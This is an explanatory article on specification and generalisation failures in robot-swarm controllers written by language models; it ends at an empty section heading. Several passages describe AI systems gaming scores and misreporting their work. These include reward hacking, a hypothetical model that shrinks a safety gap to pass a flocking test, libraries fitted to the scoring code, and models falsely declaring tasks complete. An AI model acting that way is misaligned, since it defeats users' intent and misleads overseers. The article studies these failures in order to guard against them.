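# Specification and generalisation failures in multi-robot controllers written by language models

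## How a language model programs a group of robots

A multi-robot system consists of several robots that work on one task in a shared space, such as carts in a warehouse or drones over a field. Each robot runs a controller, the program that turns what the robot senses and receives into movements. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, but researchers have recently begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write them. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the model returns source code. A controller written this way that runs without further calls to the model is called a code policy. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) established the approach for single robots, using OpenAI's Codex model to write programs that moved blocks on a table and objects in a kitchen. Groups of robots pose an extra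 problem, which is easiest to see by following one request from start to finish.

### From a sentence to running code

*GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into code running on real robots. In the demonstration, one "prey" robot moves at random, and the instruction is for the other robots to surround it, spread evenly on a circle with a radius of one metre.

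A language model first turns the instruction into constraints on what a robot must or must not do. For this task it produced six. One requires a minimum distance from other robots and obstacles. The printed instruction doesn't mention collisions, so the model added this requirement itself. It then uses the constraints to draw up a list of Python functions, which Ji and colleagues call skills. At this stage each skill has only a name and a description. Another step arranges the skills in a graph that records which function depends on which, and which constraints each one must satisfy.

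The model then writes the code, starting with the low-level functions so that the higher-level ones can build on them. A language model reviews each function against its constraints. A conventional tool then checks the code for errors without running it, and the model fixes the errors it finds. Because the review compares the code only with the listed constraints, it can miss a requirement that was left off the list.

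The system then runs the program in simulation. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, checks a video of the run to see whether the robots did the task, and the system uses the result to revise the code. A person can also suggest changes. In one example, the user says that a one-metre circle seems a bit large and suggests 0.8 metres, and the system changes only that number. The control station then copies the program to all the robots over a wireless network. Generating the code took about six minutes, installing it on the robots took two, and revising it after human feedback took another two.

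### Programming robots one at a time

"Surround the target" describes something only a group can do, but a programmer can only program individual robots. In *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, Kuckling (2023) explains that the designer must therefore predict how the robots' local behaviours, each based on what one robot perceives, will combine to produce the collective behaviour. In *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) call this the micro–macro link problem and expect it to be difficult for language models too, since their training rarely involves reasoning from individual behaviour to group outcomes.

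The problem is worst in a robot swarm. This is a multi-robot system, often a large one, in which each robot acts on local information and no central unit controls them. In GenSwarm's experiments, for example, a robot could perceive only what was within one metre. In the encircling task, a robot on a circle with a one-metre radius is two metres from the robot on the opposite side, so no robot can see whether the ring is closed.

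GenSwarm gets around this by generating two kinds of function. A local function runs aboard each robot and uses only what that robot senses or receives. A global function runs on the control station and uses information about all the robots. One of the six skills in the encircling program is global. It runs once, at the start, to give every robot an angle on the circle, and each robot then steers by its local functions. For flocking or gathering in one place, where no overall shape is needed, GenSwarm generates only local functions. The language model decides this from the task description.

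The one-time assignment removes much of the difficulty. It also means the encircling robots are not a swarm in the strict sense and depend on a plan made in advance.

### When the model does its work

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024), in *LLM2Swarm*, distinguish two ways of using language models in a swarm. In "indirect integration", a model writes the controllers before or during the mission, and the robots execute ordinary code. In "direct integration", each robot has its own language model, whose answers guide it during the mission. In their 2026 article, Strobel and colleagues call models "swarm designers" and "swarm operators".

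A language model can write the controller before the mission, as in GenSwarm, which lets people read and test the code before any robot moves. It can also rewrite the controller during the mission, so the robots can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, but then no one checks the new code before it takes effect.

Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025), in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, tested a fairly pure form of the second arrangement. Their robots set out in a square formation with no code for avoiding obstacles. When they got stuck, the current leader robot described the situation to the model DeepSeek R1, with an open-ended request to find the problem and improve the code. The leader then passed the new program to the other robots. With 34 simulated robots and 15 obstacles, the group completed its mission in 17 of 20 trials, and a demonstration with six real robots also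 worked. In the three failed trials, the model's code had dropped the mechanism that let the leader detect when other robots were stuck, and some robots stayed behind while the rest finished. Because the robots query the model only when the leader detects a problem, the new code also kept them from requesting a repair. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that the model may change and code that it may not.

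Other systems rewrite code more routinely. In *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4.1 write new code, including the code that checks whether a task is finished, whenever a task ends or a preset event occurs. They ran nine missions five times each. In one mission, six robots had to visit several regions and then enclose one of them. The success rate was 93% when the system first rewrote the user's request using a template written by experts, and 78% when it used the user's own words. Five further demonstrations used real ground robots.

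In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, a language model writes code that links each hand gesture to a movement, and a person then uses the gestures to steer a group of robots. The model does not run while the robots move, so the code changes only when the operator stops the robots and asks for an update. In one simulated demonstration, the operator asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one horizontally, but both did the same thing. The code had passed the system's automatic check, which tests only whether it is valid and compiles. The operator noticed the mistake and described it to the model, which fixed it in 25 seconds by changing one line.

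In 91.4% of 270 trials with DeepSeek v4 Pro, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the generated code matched hand-designed behaviour closely enough, judged by the positions it prescribed for the robots in a numerical simulation. In separate tests, three operators, each using a personal set of gestures, successfully steered 50 simulated robots in all 18 trials. The hardware demonstrations used four and six robots. A central station directs the whole group, so the micro–macro problem hardly arises.

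In one *LLM2Swarm* simulation, robots with a language model aboard exchanged messages written by GPT-4o while surveying crops and weeds, and correctly suspected a fault after the experimenters disabled their wheels. Their behaviour came from a stream of model outputs, so there was no finished program to test or verify in advance. Specification and generalisation failures, as defined below, concern only controllers that exist as code, whether the model wrote them before or during the mission.

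### Automatic design before language models

Researchers were automating swarm design long before they used language models for it. *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Birattari, Ligot and colleagues, 2019) describes an approach in which a person specifies a score for the mission, an algorithm searches for the controller that scores best in simulation, and the robots receive that controller. The controller is often a neural network whose connection strengths the algorithm evolves over many generations. A method named AutoMoDe instead assembles controllers from handcrafted software modules. Its original version had twelve modules.

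The score, or objective function, is the hard part. Kuckling describes two ways a bad one can make the search fail. It may not distinguish poor controllers from slightly better ones, which leaves the search without direction. Or it may reward some easily reached, mediocre behaviour, and the search settles there. Designers deal with this by building their own knowledge of the task into the function. Birattari and colleagues complain that researchers often run a method, look at the resulting behaviour, add or remove terms in the function, run it again, and publish only the final version. It is then unclear how much of the result is automatic.

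Language models remove the need for the search and for an objective function to guide it. Designers instead describe what they want in words, and the model draws on what it learned about robotics and code in training. Strobel and colleagues expect the design effort to shift to wording prompts, much as it had earlier shifted from writing controllers to writing objective functions.

GenSwarm also differs from an optimiser in how it uses scores. An optimiser works directly on the score and will exploit any gap between the score and what the designer wanted. Ji and colleagues score GenSwarm's code only after it is written, to count successes, so a gap makes the success rate misleading but doesn't affect the code.

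### How often the programs succeed

Counting successes requires a success criterion, a measurable condition for whether a run passes or fails. Ji and colleagues set numerical thresholds for ten tasks, including encircling, flocking, exploring an area and forming a line. They ran each task 100 times in simulation, from instruction to execution, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the language model. Of the 1,000 trials, 81% met the criterion for their task.

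They then compared GenSwarm with three other methods on six of the tasks, using GPT-4o throughout and again running 100 simulated trials of each method on each task. One of the three, MetaGPT, is a general framework in which several language-model agents develop software together, and it was not designed for robots.

| Method | Average success rate, six tasks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GenSwarm | 74% |
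| GenSwarm without video feedback | 71% |
| Code as Policies | 40% |
| LLM2Swarm | 40% |
| MetaGPT | 37% |

The earlier preprint by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 31% for MetaGPT, a figure that still circulates. The preprint also excluded trials in which the code from MetaGPT or Code as Policies did not run, a rule that the journal article does not mention.

GenSwarm has a large lead over the other methods. The versions with and without video feedback differ by only three points, which could easily be chance with 600 trials for each version. GenSwarm's advantage probably comes from the earlier steps (the constraints, the skill graph and the reviews), though the experiment does not separate their effects.

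The wording of the request made a much bigger difference. Ji and colleagues tried seven styles of instruction. Those that told the robots how to proceed led to success in 74% to 78% of trials, while those that gave only the goal or a loose description led to success in 56% or 57%. All the other evaluations used the most successful style. For encircling, for instance, the instruction already stated that each robot has a specific angle and must adjust its position as the prey moves, which is a fair part of the design. The headline success rates therefore apply to users who have some idea of how the task should be done, and those who know only what they want should expect a rate closer to 56%.

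Hand-tuned controllers from the robotics literature still did better on average than GenSwarm's programs, although the best of these programs came close on some tasks. Ji and colleagues also report high success rates with DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since superseded all four and would very likely score higher. The article's main text does not give the number of robots in these trials, so it is harder to tell how the success rates depend on group size.

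### Two kinds of failure

About one GenSwarm program in five missed its success criterion. When a program fails the test, the developer knows that it is bad and can generate another. Programs that pass the test but do not meet a specification are more troublesome. A specification is a statement of what the robots must and must not do, given in words, as a formula or as a set of tests.

A specification failure occurs when a program meets its success criterion but not the intention behind it. For example, robots that should surround a target evenly might all bunch on one side, each at the correct distance. The run would still pass a criterion that averages only the error in distance, as GenSwarm's does for this task.

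A generalisation failure occurs when a program does what its user intended under the tested conditions, but not under others it was meant to handle. A controller that assigns each robot an angle once, at the start, might close the ring in every test. If two robots break down during a real mission, the others keep their old angles and leave a gap.

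## When the success criterion differs from what was asked

Someone who asks a group of robots to gather usually wants all of them in one place, undamaged and fairly soon. The user puts that intention into words, and a language model turns the words into constraints and the constraints into code. A researcher turns the same intention into a success criterion, which a computer applies to what the robots did to calculate a success rate. Because the code and the criterion are developed separately, either can be wrong while the other is right.

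### Losses along the way

Huang and colleagues note that users' mission descriptions often fail to spell out the individual tasks or which of them must come first. They tested an expert-written template on three groups of missions, with 15 simulated runs in each. Successes rose from 13 to 15 on simple missions, from 11 to 14 on missions that needed movements missing from the system's library, and from 11 to 13 on the most complex ones. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each is only two or three runs, but all three groups improved. The template makes the model fill in every field, but the model still has to guess anything the user never mentioned.

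The next step, which turns the instruction into constraints, can add requirements as well as lose them. The collision rule that GenSwarm's model added to the encircling task includes a safety margin that is a sensible guess, since the user gave no value for it. Ji and colleagues assume that the list of constraints fully captures the task, and every later step relies on it. No step before the simulation compares the list with what the user meant.

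Checking whether a success criterion matches what was asked is hard to automate. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025) describes a system in which a language model assigns subtasks to a mixed team of robots. An automatic check stopped every subtask that the robots could not physically carry out, but the system had no equivalent check for whether a subtask served the mission. In one experiment, the model misread a report that a robot had failed and reported the mission as a success.

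A model can understand the request and still write faulty code, and a researcher can choose a success criterion that doesn't measure what was asked. GenSwarm is useful for studying poor criteria because Ji and colleagues published the exact instruction and formula for each of their ten tasks.

### Bad runs that pass

In GenSwarm's aggregation task, the robots must gather as quickly as possible without colliding. A run passes if every robot is less than 1 metre from its nearest neighbour.

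In the coverage task, the robots must divide the arena into as many sections as there are robots, and each must move to the centre of its own section. A run passes if the smallest upright rectangle around all the robots fills more than 80% of the arena and the variance of the nearest-neighbour distances is below 0.1. The variance limit is meant to show even spacing.

Suppose four robots in a 5 by 5 metre arena centred at (0, 0) stop at (−2.4, −2.4), (−2.4, −2.0), (2.4, 2.4) and (2.4, 2.0). Two are in one corner and two in the opposite corner. They have neither gathered nor covered the arena, but they pass both tests.

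They can pass a third. In the pursuing task, the robots must follow a lead robot and stay together. Ji and colleagues describe one of its two measures as the average distance between the robots and the leader, but their formula computes the distance from the robots' average position to the leader. If the leader is at the centre of the arena, that distance is zero, although no robot is within 3 metres of it. (This assumes that the leader does not count as one of the robots.)

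| Task | Measure | Needed to pass | Value for the four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Largest nearest-neighbour distance | Below 1 m | 0.4 m |
| Coverage | Share of the arena inside the rectangle | Above 80% | 92% |
| Coverage | Variance of nearest-neighbour distances | Below 0.1 | 0 |
| Pursuing | Distance from average position to leader | Below 1 m | 0 m |
| Pursuing | Largest nearest-neighbour distance | Below 1 m | 0.4 m |

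These results are calculations from the published formulas, which are the same in the preprint and the journal article. Ji and colleagues did not report robots behaving this way. GenSwarm did not use the criteria to generate code, so nothing pushed it towards such arrangements.

Still, robots could end up in separate groups without anyone trying to fool the test. If each robot moves towards the neighbours it detects within its 1-metre range, a scattered group may well form several clusters that never merge. That run would meet the aggregation criterion as long as no robot ended up alone. A better measure is the largest distance between any two robots, which Strobel and colleagues mention as a way to evaluate aggregation. For the four robots above, it is 6.8 metres.

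Other criteria leave out part of the instruction. In the crossing task, each robot must swap sides with the robot farthest from it while keeping at least 15 centimetres from everything else. The score counts only arrivals, so robots that scrape against each other in the middle can still succeed. The aggregation and pursuing scores also leave out collisions.

A run can also pass with one robot far out of place if the criterion uses an average. The encircling criterion requires the robots' average error in distance from the prey to be below 0.1 metres. If nine robots are exactly on the 1-metre circle and the tenth is 5 centimetres from the prey's centre, the average error is 0.095 metres and the run passes. The error allowed for a single robot grows with the size of the group, so one robot in a hundred could be almost 10 metres out of place if the others were exactly on the circle. The crossing,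 exploration and clustering tasks avoid this problem because they require every robot to arrive or every landmark to be visited.

GenSwarm is not unusual in this. Nazzari and colleagues built a system that lets a person steer robots with gestures. They score a formation by sorting the distances between all pairs of robots and comparing them with the sorted distances for a hand-designed formation. Rotating a formation leaves these distances unchanged. For example, if four robots stand at the corners of a 2-metre square, stretching the square to 3 metres either vertically or horizontally gives distances of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3.6 and 3.6 metres, so the score does not distinguish between the two.

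Confusing these two directions resembles the mistake in the live demonstration by Nazzari and colleagues, where the gestures for vertical and horizontal deformation did the same thing. If the robots had started in a square, the formula would have given both gestures a perfect score. They used this formula for their 90 trials on deforming shapes, so some of the successes could in principle have been stretches in the wrong direction.

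### Good runs that fail

A program can also fail the criterion despite doing exactly what the user asked. In GenSwarm's flocking task, the robots must stay together, move in step and keep at least 0.5 metres apart. To count as a success, the variance of their positions must be below 1, and the dynamic time warping distance between their trajectories, averaged over all pairs of robots, must be below 500. Dynamic time warping pairs the points of two paths in order, but can pair one point with several, so it can match the paths even if one runs ahead of the other. The distance is the smallest total that any such pairing gives, and each trajectory has 1,000 points.

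If two robots stand still 0.3 metres apart, every pair of points is 0.3 metres apart, so the distances total 300. Their variance is tiny, and the run passes, even though the robots have not moved and are closer together than the instruction allows.

Suppose two robots drive side by side in straight lines, 0.6 metres apart. They move in step, stay together and keep their distance. But every point on one path is at least 0.6 metres from every point on the other, so the total is at least 600 and the run fails.

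Two robots driving side by side in parallel lines can't satisfy both the instruction and the criterion, because the instruction requires a gap of at least 0.5 metres and the criterion requires less than 0.5. Robots driving in single file can satisfy both, because the method can match the follower's path to the leader's earlier path. Two such robots 0.6 metres apart would pass after driving about a metre. The test therefore favours columns over rows, though the instruction doesn't specify either.

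The coverage criterion conflicts more seriously with its instruction. If four robots divide the square arena into four equal squares and each drives to the centre of its own, the rectangle around them fills 25% of the arena, far below the required 80%. With 16 robots in a four-by-four grid, it fills 56%. For a *k*-by-*k* grid, the fraction is ((*k* − 1)/*k*)², which first exceeds 80% when *k* is 10, or with 100 robots.

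If coverage programs passed at close to GenSwarm's average rate of 81% with groups of ordinary laboratory size, then probably either the scoring code differs from the printed formula or the programs spread the robots more widely than instructed. In the second case, the success rate would include programs that did not follow the instruction.

### Telling the causes apart

When a user is unhappy with a program, it helps to check whether the program followed the instruction and whether it met the success criterion, because the repair depends on the answers.

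| Followed the instruction? | Met the criterion? | Likely cause | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unstated requirement | The instruction, and then the criterion |
| No | Yes | Wrong measure | The criterion, and then the code |
| Yes | No | Contradictory measure | The criterion |
| No | No | Coding error | The code |

An unstated requirement or a wrong measure leads to a specification failure, because the program passes without doing what the user wanted. A contradictory measure makes a good program look bad. If developers generate several programs and keep only those that pass, such a measure will make them discard the good ones.

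A coding error normally shows up as a failed test, but the gesture mix-up didn't because the code only had to compile. The request was clear enough, since the user had asked for two different behaviours. Calling this a specification failure would be a stretch, because nobody would take "it compiles" as a measure of whether the robots do their job.

The table applies only if one can tell whether a program followed its instruction, which may be a matter of opinion when the instruction is vague. It also applies only if there is a single success criterion, which is not the case in the best-documented failures in groups of robots.

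### The robots that stayed behind

In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 rewrote the program of 34 robots (25 ground and 9 flying) that had got stuck. In three of the 20 trials, the new code could no longer detect stuck robots. The robots used a "self-organizing nervous system", software that lets them arrange themselves into a temporary hierarchy. Each robot passes what it senses up to the next level, so the leader at the top can estimate where the whole group and the obstacles are. The leader can also set the group's overall motion. A language model can then write the group's behaviour directly, without working out which individual behaviours would produce it.

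When the leader stops moving forward, it starts a timer, and if the timer passes a limit, it contacts the model. Its message describes the robots' wheels and sensors, the sizes of robots and obstacles, the desired safety distance, the mission and the format of the code. The message also includes the positions of the robots and obstacles the leader has detected, followed by the open-ended request to improve the code. Each robot that receives the new program passes it on to its neighbours.

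In one published reply, each robot steers away from obstacles that are too close while the leader keeps moving forward. In another, the leader also looks for obstacles ahead, slows down and turns the group towards the emptier side. The hardware demonstration used four ground robots, two flying robots tethered to the ceiling, and only two obstacles.

With three failures in only 20 trials, the underlying failure rate is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

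In the published pseudocode, the timer, the request for help and the step that accepts a new program from a neighbour are all inside the function that the model rewrites, so a rewrite could remove the detection code. Neither of the two example replies contains any of these parts, though the examples may be condensed and the full replies could have kept them. If successful replies also dropped them, the loss would matter only if the new obstacle avoidance failed and a robot got stuck again.

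The researchers counted a trial as successful only when the last robot had passed the last obstacle, so they correctly counted these three trials as failures. By that measure, there was no specification failure. The robots, however, could not apply the measure themselves. Their only check during the mission was whether the leader detected that something had stopped. After the rewrite, the leader was moving forward and detected nothing, so the mission passed this check. The pseudocode also summarises the mission given to the model as moving forward at a desired speed, which the leader did. If the message contained no more than this, it left out the requirements that every robot should arrive and that the model should keep the code that detects stuck robots.

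A generalisation failure requires a program that did what was intended under tested conditions, and nobody tested these programs before they ran on the robots. The model did write its code in response to particular obstacles, so the code may have worked for those and failed at later ones, but Zhu and colleagues do not report where in the arena the robots got stuck.

An unstated requirement therefore seems the best explanation. The model was given an open-ended request to improve some code and was not told to keep the detection code. One could argue that a competent programmer would have kept it anyway, which would make its removal simply a coding error. Two experiments would help to decide. If the failures disappear when the message includes an instruction to keep the detection code, the original wording caused them. If the same programs succeed with fewer obstacles, a generalisation failure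 becomes more likely.

### How much the wording matters

If missing words cause failures, more detailed instructions should help. Ji and colleagues tried seven styles of instruction, and their full results show which details mattered.

| What the instruction contained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Goal and method, in one coherent paragraph | 78% |
| Goal and method, simply joined together | 74% |
| Method only | 74% |
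| Method added to a structured layout | 74% |
| Goal in a structured layout | 57% |
| Everyday description | 57% |
| Goal only | 56% |

Leaving out the goal did not lower performance compared with combining the goal and method, but leaving out the method lowered it by 18 points. Layout made almost no difference.

An instruction can make the goal clear without giving a method. "Spread evenly on a circle with a radius of 1 metre, centred on the prey" leaves little doubt about what the user wants, so a model that fails at that task has probably failed to work out how to do it. The 18 points seem to measure mostly the difficulty of designing the behaviour, and only partly the difficulty of understanding the request. Ji and colleagues do warn about ambiguous instructions, but their earlier preprint fits this reading. In it, a detailed encircling instruction still led to failures, and a much shorter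 one sometimes succeeded.

Nazzari and colleagues come closer to testing ambiguity itself. In 270 trials, they varied how detailed their requests to the three models were. All three models succeeded every time at simple movements and at changes to an existing behaviour, even when the request gave little detail. When the user asked for a new shape, the models succeeded in 22 of 24 trials with highly detailed requests, but in only 16 of 24 with moderately detailed ones and 17 of 24 with the least detailed. Nazzari and colleagues suggest that a new shape leaves far more choices open than a direction of movement does.

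Some of those failures may not be real failures, because the test compares each result with one hand-designed shape. If a short request fits several shapes, the model can choose a reasonable one and still fail because the researchers had another in mind. A user watching the robots might have accepted the model's choice or corrected it with one more sentence.

Evidence from single robots is mixed. *RoboInspector* (2025) covers 168 combinations of manipulation task, instruction and language model, with 50 trials of each. On simple tasks, the success rate rose from about 70% with the least detailed instructions to about 82% with the most detailed. More detail also helped with harder tasks.

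*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports a less regular pattern. The language model had to turn a task description for a simulated humanoid robot into a formal model that a learning algorithm could use to train a controller. When the description was underspecified, the paper's own method succeeded in eight of ten trials, OpenAI's Codex in seven, Gemini 3 in three, and GPT-5.2 and Claude in none. Codex did much better than it had with the detailed description. Extra detail can evidently hurt performance, perhaps by committing a system to a formulation it handles badly. Ten trials per system is a small sample, but the differences between systems are too large to be explained by chance alone.

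### When the criterion becomes a target

A flawed criterion does more damage once developers use it to improve programs. Strobel and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a numerical measure, a person or a vision-language model evaluates the robots' behaviour, and the result goes into the next prompt. This is a natural way to improve a controller, but it pushes the model's programs towards satisfying the measure even when the measure is wrong.

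Researchers call the result reward hacking or specification gaming, meaning that a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping categories. In one, the score itself is flawed, as with the aggregation formula that accepts two groups in opposite corners. In the other, the score may be reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing restriction. For example, the crossing task would become trivial in a simulator that let robots drive through each other. Fixing the first kind of failure means changing the score, and fixing the second means changing the simulator. The crossing task also shows why the categories overlap, since either penalising collisions in the score or making the robots solid in the simulator would fix the problem.

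Recent models can behave this way without training on a particular score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid-based environments without task-specific training. The models did well on the score they could see and worse on hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes coding problems in which one test is wrong, and counts it as gaming when a model writes code that passes every test. Neither paper concerns robot controllers, but a coding model given GenSwarm's flocking criterion as a test would similarly face a test that differs from what was asked.

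One response is to avoid writing a score by hand. *Show me what you want* (2023) comes from the older tradition of automatic swarm design. Its method, Demo-Cho, infers an objective function from demonstrations of the desired group behaviour, then assembles a controller from ready-made modules. The demonstrations must still show whatever matters. A requirement such as "wait for robots that get stuck" will be missing if no robot gets stuck in any of them.

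Another response is to let a model judge the results. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, points out that defining success numerically can be as hard as designing the reward that a learning system maximises. During the search, its method therefore uses a language model or vision-language model to pick the best driver instead of a numerical measure of success. Such judges also make mistakes, but they can take account of things that nobody put into a formula.

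The flocking task shows what could go wrong when a model is given a numerical target. Suppose a model writes a program in which two robots drive side by side, 0.6 metres apart as instructed, then learns that the trajectory score is 600 and must be below 500. It could rearrange the robots into single file, but reducing the gap to 0.4 metres is simpler and lowers the score to 400. The program would then pass with the robots closer together than the user said was safe.

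## Errors in the tests and judges that accept a program

When a language model's program fails, the model can read the result, change the code and try again. It stops when a judge decides that the program works. The judge may be code that reads the simulator, a test that a model wrote, a vision-language model or a person. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey such systems and point out that the effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. If the judge only counts successes, accepting a bad program inflates the success rate. If it also decides which programs to keep, the bad program goes into a library and later programs build on it.

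Nearly all measurements of these judges come from single robots, mostly arms that move objects on a tabletop. Whether a result carries over to groups of robots depends on what caused the errors. The last column of this table is therefore inference, which the sections below explain.

| Judge | What it can see | Typical errors | Added difficulty with a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading the simulator | Exact positions, contacts and commands | Missing, extra or wrong conditions | A few numbers must describe many robots |
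| Test written by a model | Whatever the program or simulator exposes | The same misreading as in the program | Tests may cover each robot but not the whole |
| Vision-language model | Images or video | Missed contact, and failures taken for successes | One misplaced robot is easy to overlook |
| Person | The scene, and what the user meant | Disagreement and lapses of attention | Nobody can watch every robot at once |

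### Code that reads the simulator

In a simulator, a short program can check a task using the exact position of every object, but it can still check for the wrong thing. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for simulated robot arms and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One checker accepted a bottle as thrown away after the robot knocked it off the table and it rolled into the right region. Another rejected a shoe on a mat because the toe pointed the wrong way, although the instruction didn't specify a direction. In one task, the instruction was to turn the stove on, but the checker required it to be off. Fixing the bugs raised one method's success rate on a task by 52.8 percentage points and moved it from last place to first.

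Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, automated this kind of audit. A language model compares the instruction with the checker, looks for a situation in which the checker would give the wrong result, and builds it in the simulator. A second model, which never sees the code, then judges pictures of the result. The researchers found 61 defects in 142 tasks from three benchmarks. Of these, 40 let incomplete work pass and 21 rejected work that followed the instruction. One checker tested whether the gripper had received the command to open, and it reported success while the gripper still held the object 21 centimetres above its stand.

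Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored the same runs again. Up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a controller changed, but the ranking of the controllers stayed the same. The controllers were neural networks trained on demonstrations, so code policies might trigger the checkers' defects more or less often.

Checkers can also reject a sensible program. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a coding agent controls a simulated robot with very little ready-made software. Li and colleagues report that of 413 failed episodes, 79 involved a criterion that the instruction did not state and 19 involved one that contradicted the instruction, together almost a quarter of the failures. In 14 episodes, the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the checker required more than 140.

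These errors come from rules that people wrote, so they should also occur in tests of robot groups. A checker for a drone formation could repeat the gripper mistake by reading each drone's target position instead of its actual one. GenSwarm's aggregation formula already lacks a condition, so it accepts two separate clusters. Momentary success could be a particular problem, because robots that cross an arena to swap sides may briefly look as if they had gathered in the middle. Song and colleagues guard against this by requiring success to last for one second, although a slow-moving group would need longer.

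### Letting the model read the scoring code

Some developers show the model the code that will score its programs. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, using RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra wrote and ran the code that moved the arms. Between rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 studied the attempts and revised a library of functions and written advice for GPT-6 Astra. Each task had its own library, which Claude revised over five rounds using five practice arrangements of the objects. The researchers then froze each library and tested it on 20 new arrangements.

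In one condition, Opus saw recordings of the attempts and learned only whether each had succeeded. In the other, it also read the scoring code and the partial scores. GPT-6 Astra never saw the scoring code.

On the nine tasks where the scoring code matched the instruction, the success rate was 81% with access to the code and 83% without. On the other 16, the code differed from the instruction, usually because it included an extra requirement. In one of these tasks, the robot had to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on the red button, but this requirement was not in the instruction. Access to the code raised the success rate on the 16 tasks from 27.8% to 51.6%.

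The researchers also rewrote the criteria for these tasks to match the instructions and applied both the original and rewritten criteria to the same 320 attempts in each condition.

| What Opus saw | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| Scoring code and partial scores as well | 51.6% | 45.0% |

The library written with access to the code lost its whole advantage when the criteria were rewritten, although the robot behaved identically under both sets. In the button task, that library passed all 20 tests under the original criteria and none under the rewritten ones.

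In a further test on ten tasks, Opus read the rewritten criteria instead of the originals. The resulting library succeeded in 65% of attempts under the rewritten criteria but only 13.5% under the originals. Access to the code didn't help with unfamiliar tasks either. On ten new tasks, a library from the success-only condition succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts, one from the other condition in 71, and an empty library in 65.

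Huang, Bi and colleagues wrote the new criteria themselves, so another reading of the instructions would give somewhat different figures. The lead from access shrank by 25.9 points when the criteria changed, but the size of that effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 54.4. Some of what Opus found in the code was real information about the task, such as an object's required final state. The researchers argue that such requirements belong in the instruction.

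The experiment used one robot, but the effect came from a mismatch between the instruction and the score, and GenSwarm's published criteria contain several such mismatches. For example, a model that read the coverage formula could learn to send a few robots towards the walls, even if the group then divided the space badly.

### Tests that share the program's mistake

If no checker exists, a model can write one, as GPT-4.1 did for the robot teams in *Compositional Coordination*. But a model may misread the request and build the same misreading into both the program and its test.

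Suppose a user asks a model for a controller that keeps 30-centimetre-wide robots half a metre apart, meaning the gap between them. If the model measures from centre to centre instead, both its controller and its test will allow gaps of only 20 centimetres, and repeating the test won't reveal the error.

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven frontier models improve robot programs through practice, mostly on simulated arms. One agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The paper reports that the detector later marked 699 attempts as successful and was wrong in 91% of them. Each false success ended the attempt early, and the agent saved it in memory as fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

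Models also differ in how often they wrongly declare their own work finished. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrongly declared completion in 24% of its failed robot runs and gave up in the rest. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly declared completion in 45% of its failed runs.

Shared misreadings don't depend on the robot being an arm, so they should also occur with groups of robots. Groups add another source of error, because a model may test that each robot keeps its distance and reaches its assigned place but not that the places form the shape the user wanted. If the assignment is wrong, every individual test passes even though the group fails to form that shape.

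### Judging from video

Real robots have no simulator state to read, so developers often ask a vision-language model whether the task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, most of them real. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, for which guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, and no judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts.

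The judges did well when success could be seen from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether two things touched. One model's reasoning suggested that it tended to read unclear evidence as success. Combining judges helped little, with a majority vote of the best three scoring 0.78 against 0.76 for the best one alone. Cropping the picture to the area that showed whether the task had succeeded raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points.

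Newer models would probably do better. Li and colleagues cite one recent judge that assessed 93.3% of 90 checkpoints correctly, though every error it made was to accept a failed or unfinished task as a success. They also cite evidence that wording can change a verdict. When paraphrases of an instruction differed only in vocabulary, GPT-5.1 rated the same recording a success under one and a failure under another in 15% of cases.

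The contact results probably matter less for groups that only move around. Gathering, flocking and encircling depend on position, which an overhead camera shows well. A minimum distance of 15 centimetres is harder to see in a wide arena, and a brief collision may fall between two frames. Cropping would also be less useful, because the robot that determines success or failure could be anywhere. Video doesn't show whether robots received each other's messages. These limits may partly explain why GenSwarm gained only three points from video feedback.

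People can recognise a requirement that nobody wrote down, as when the operator noticed that two gestures had the same effect. They also disagree with each other. Li and colleagues describe a study in which three users reviewed the same 30 model-generated simulated tasks and approved 80%, 63% and 41% of them. Even people who agree on what counts as success may not notice when one of fifty robots on a screen has stopped.

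### Choosing among many programs

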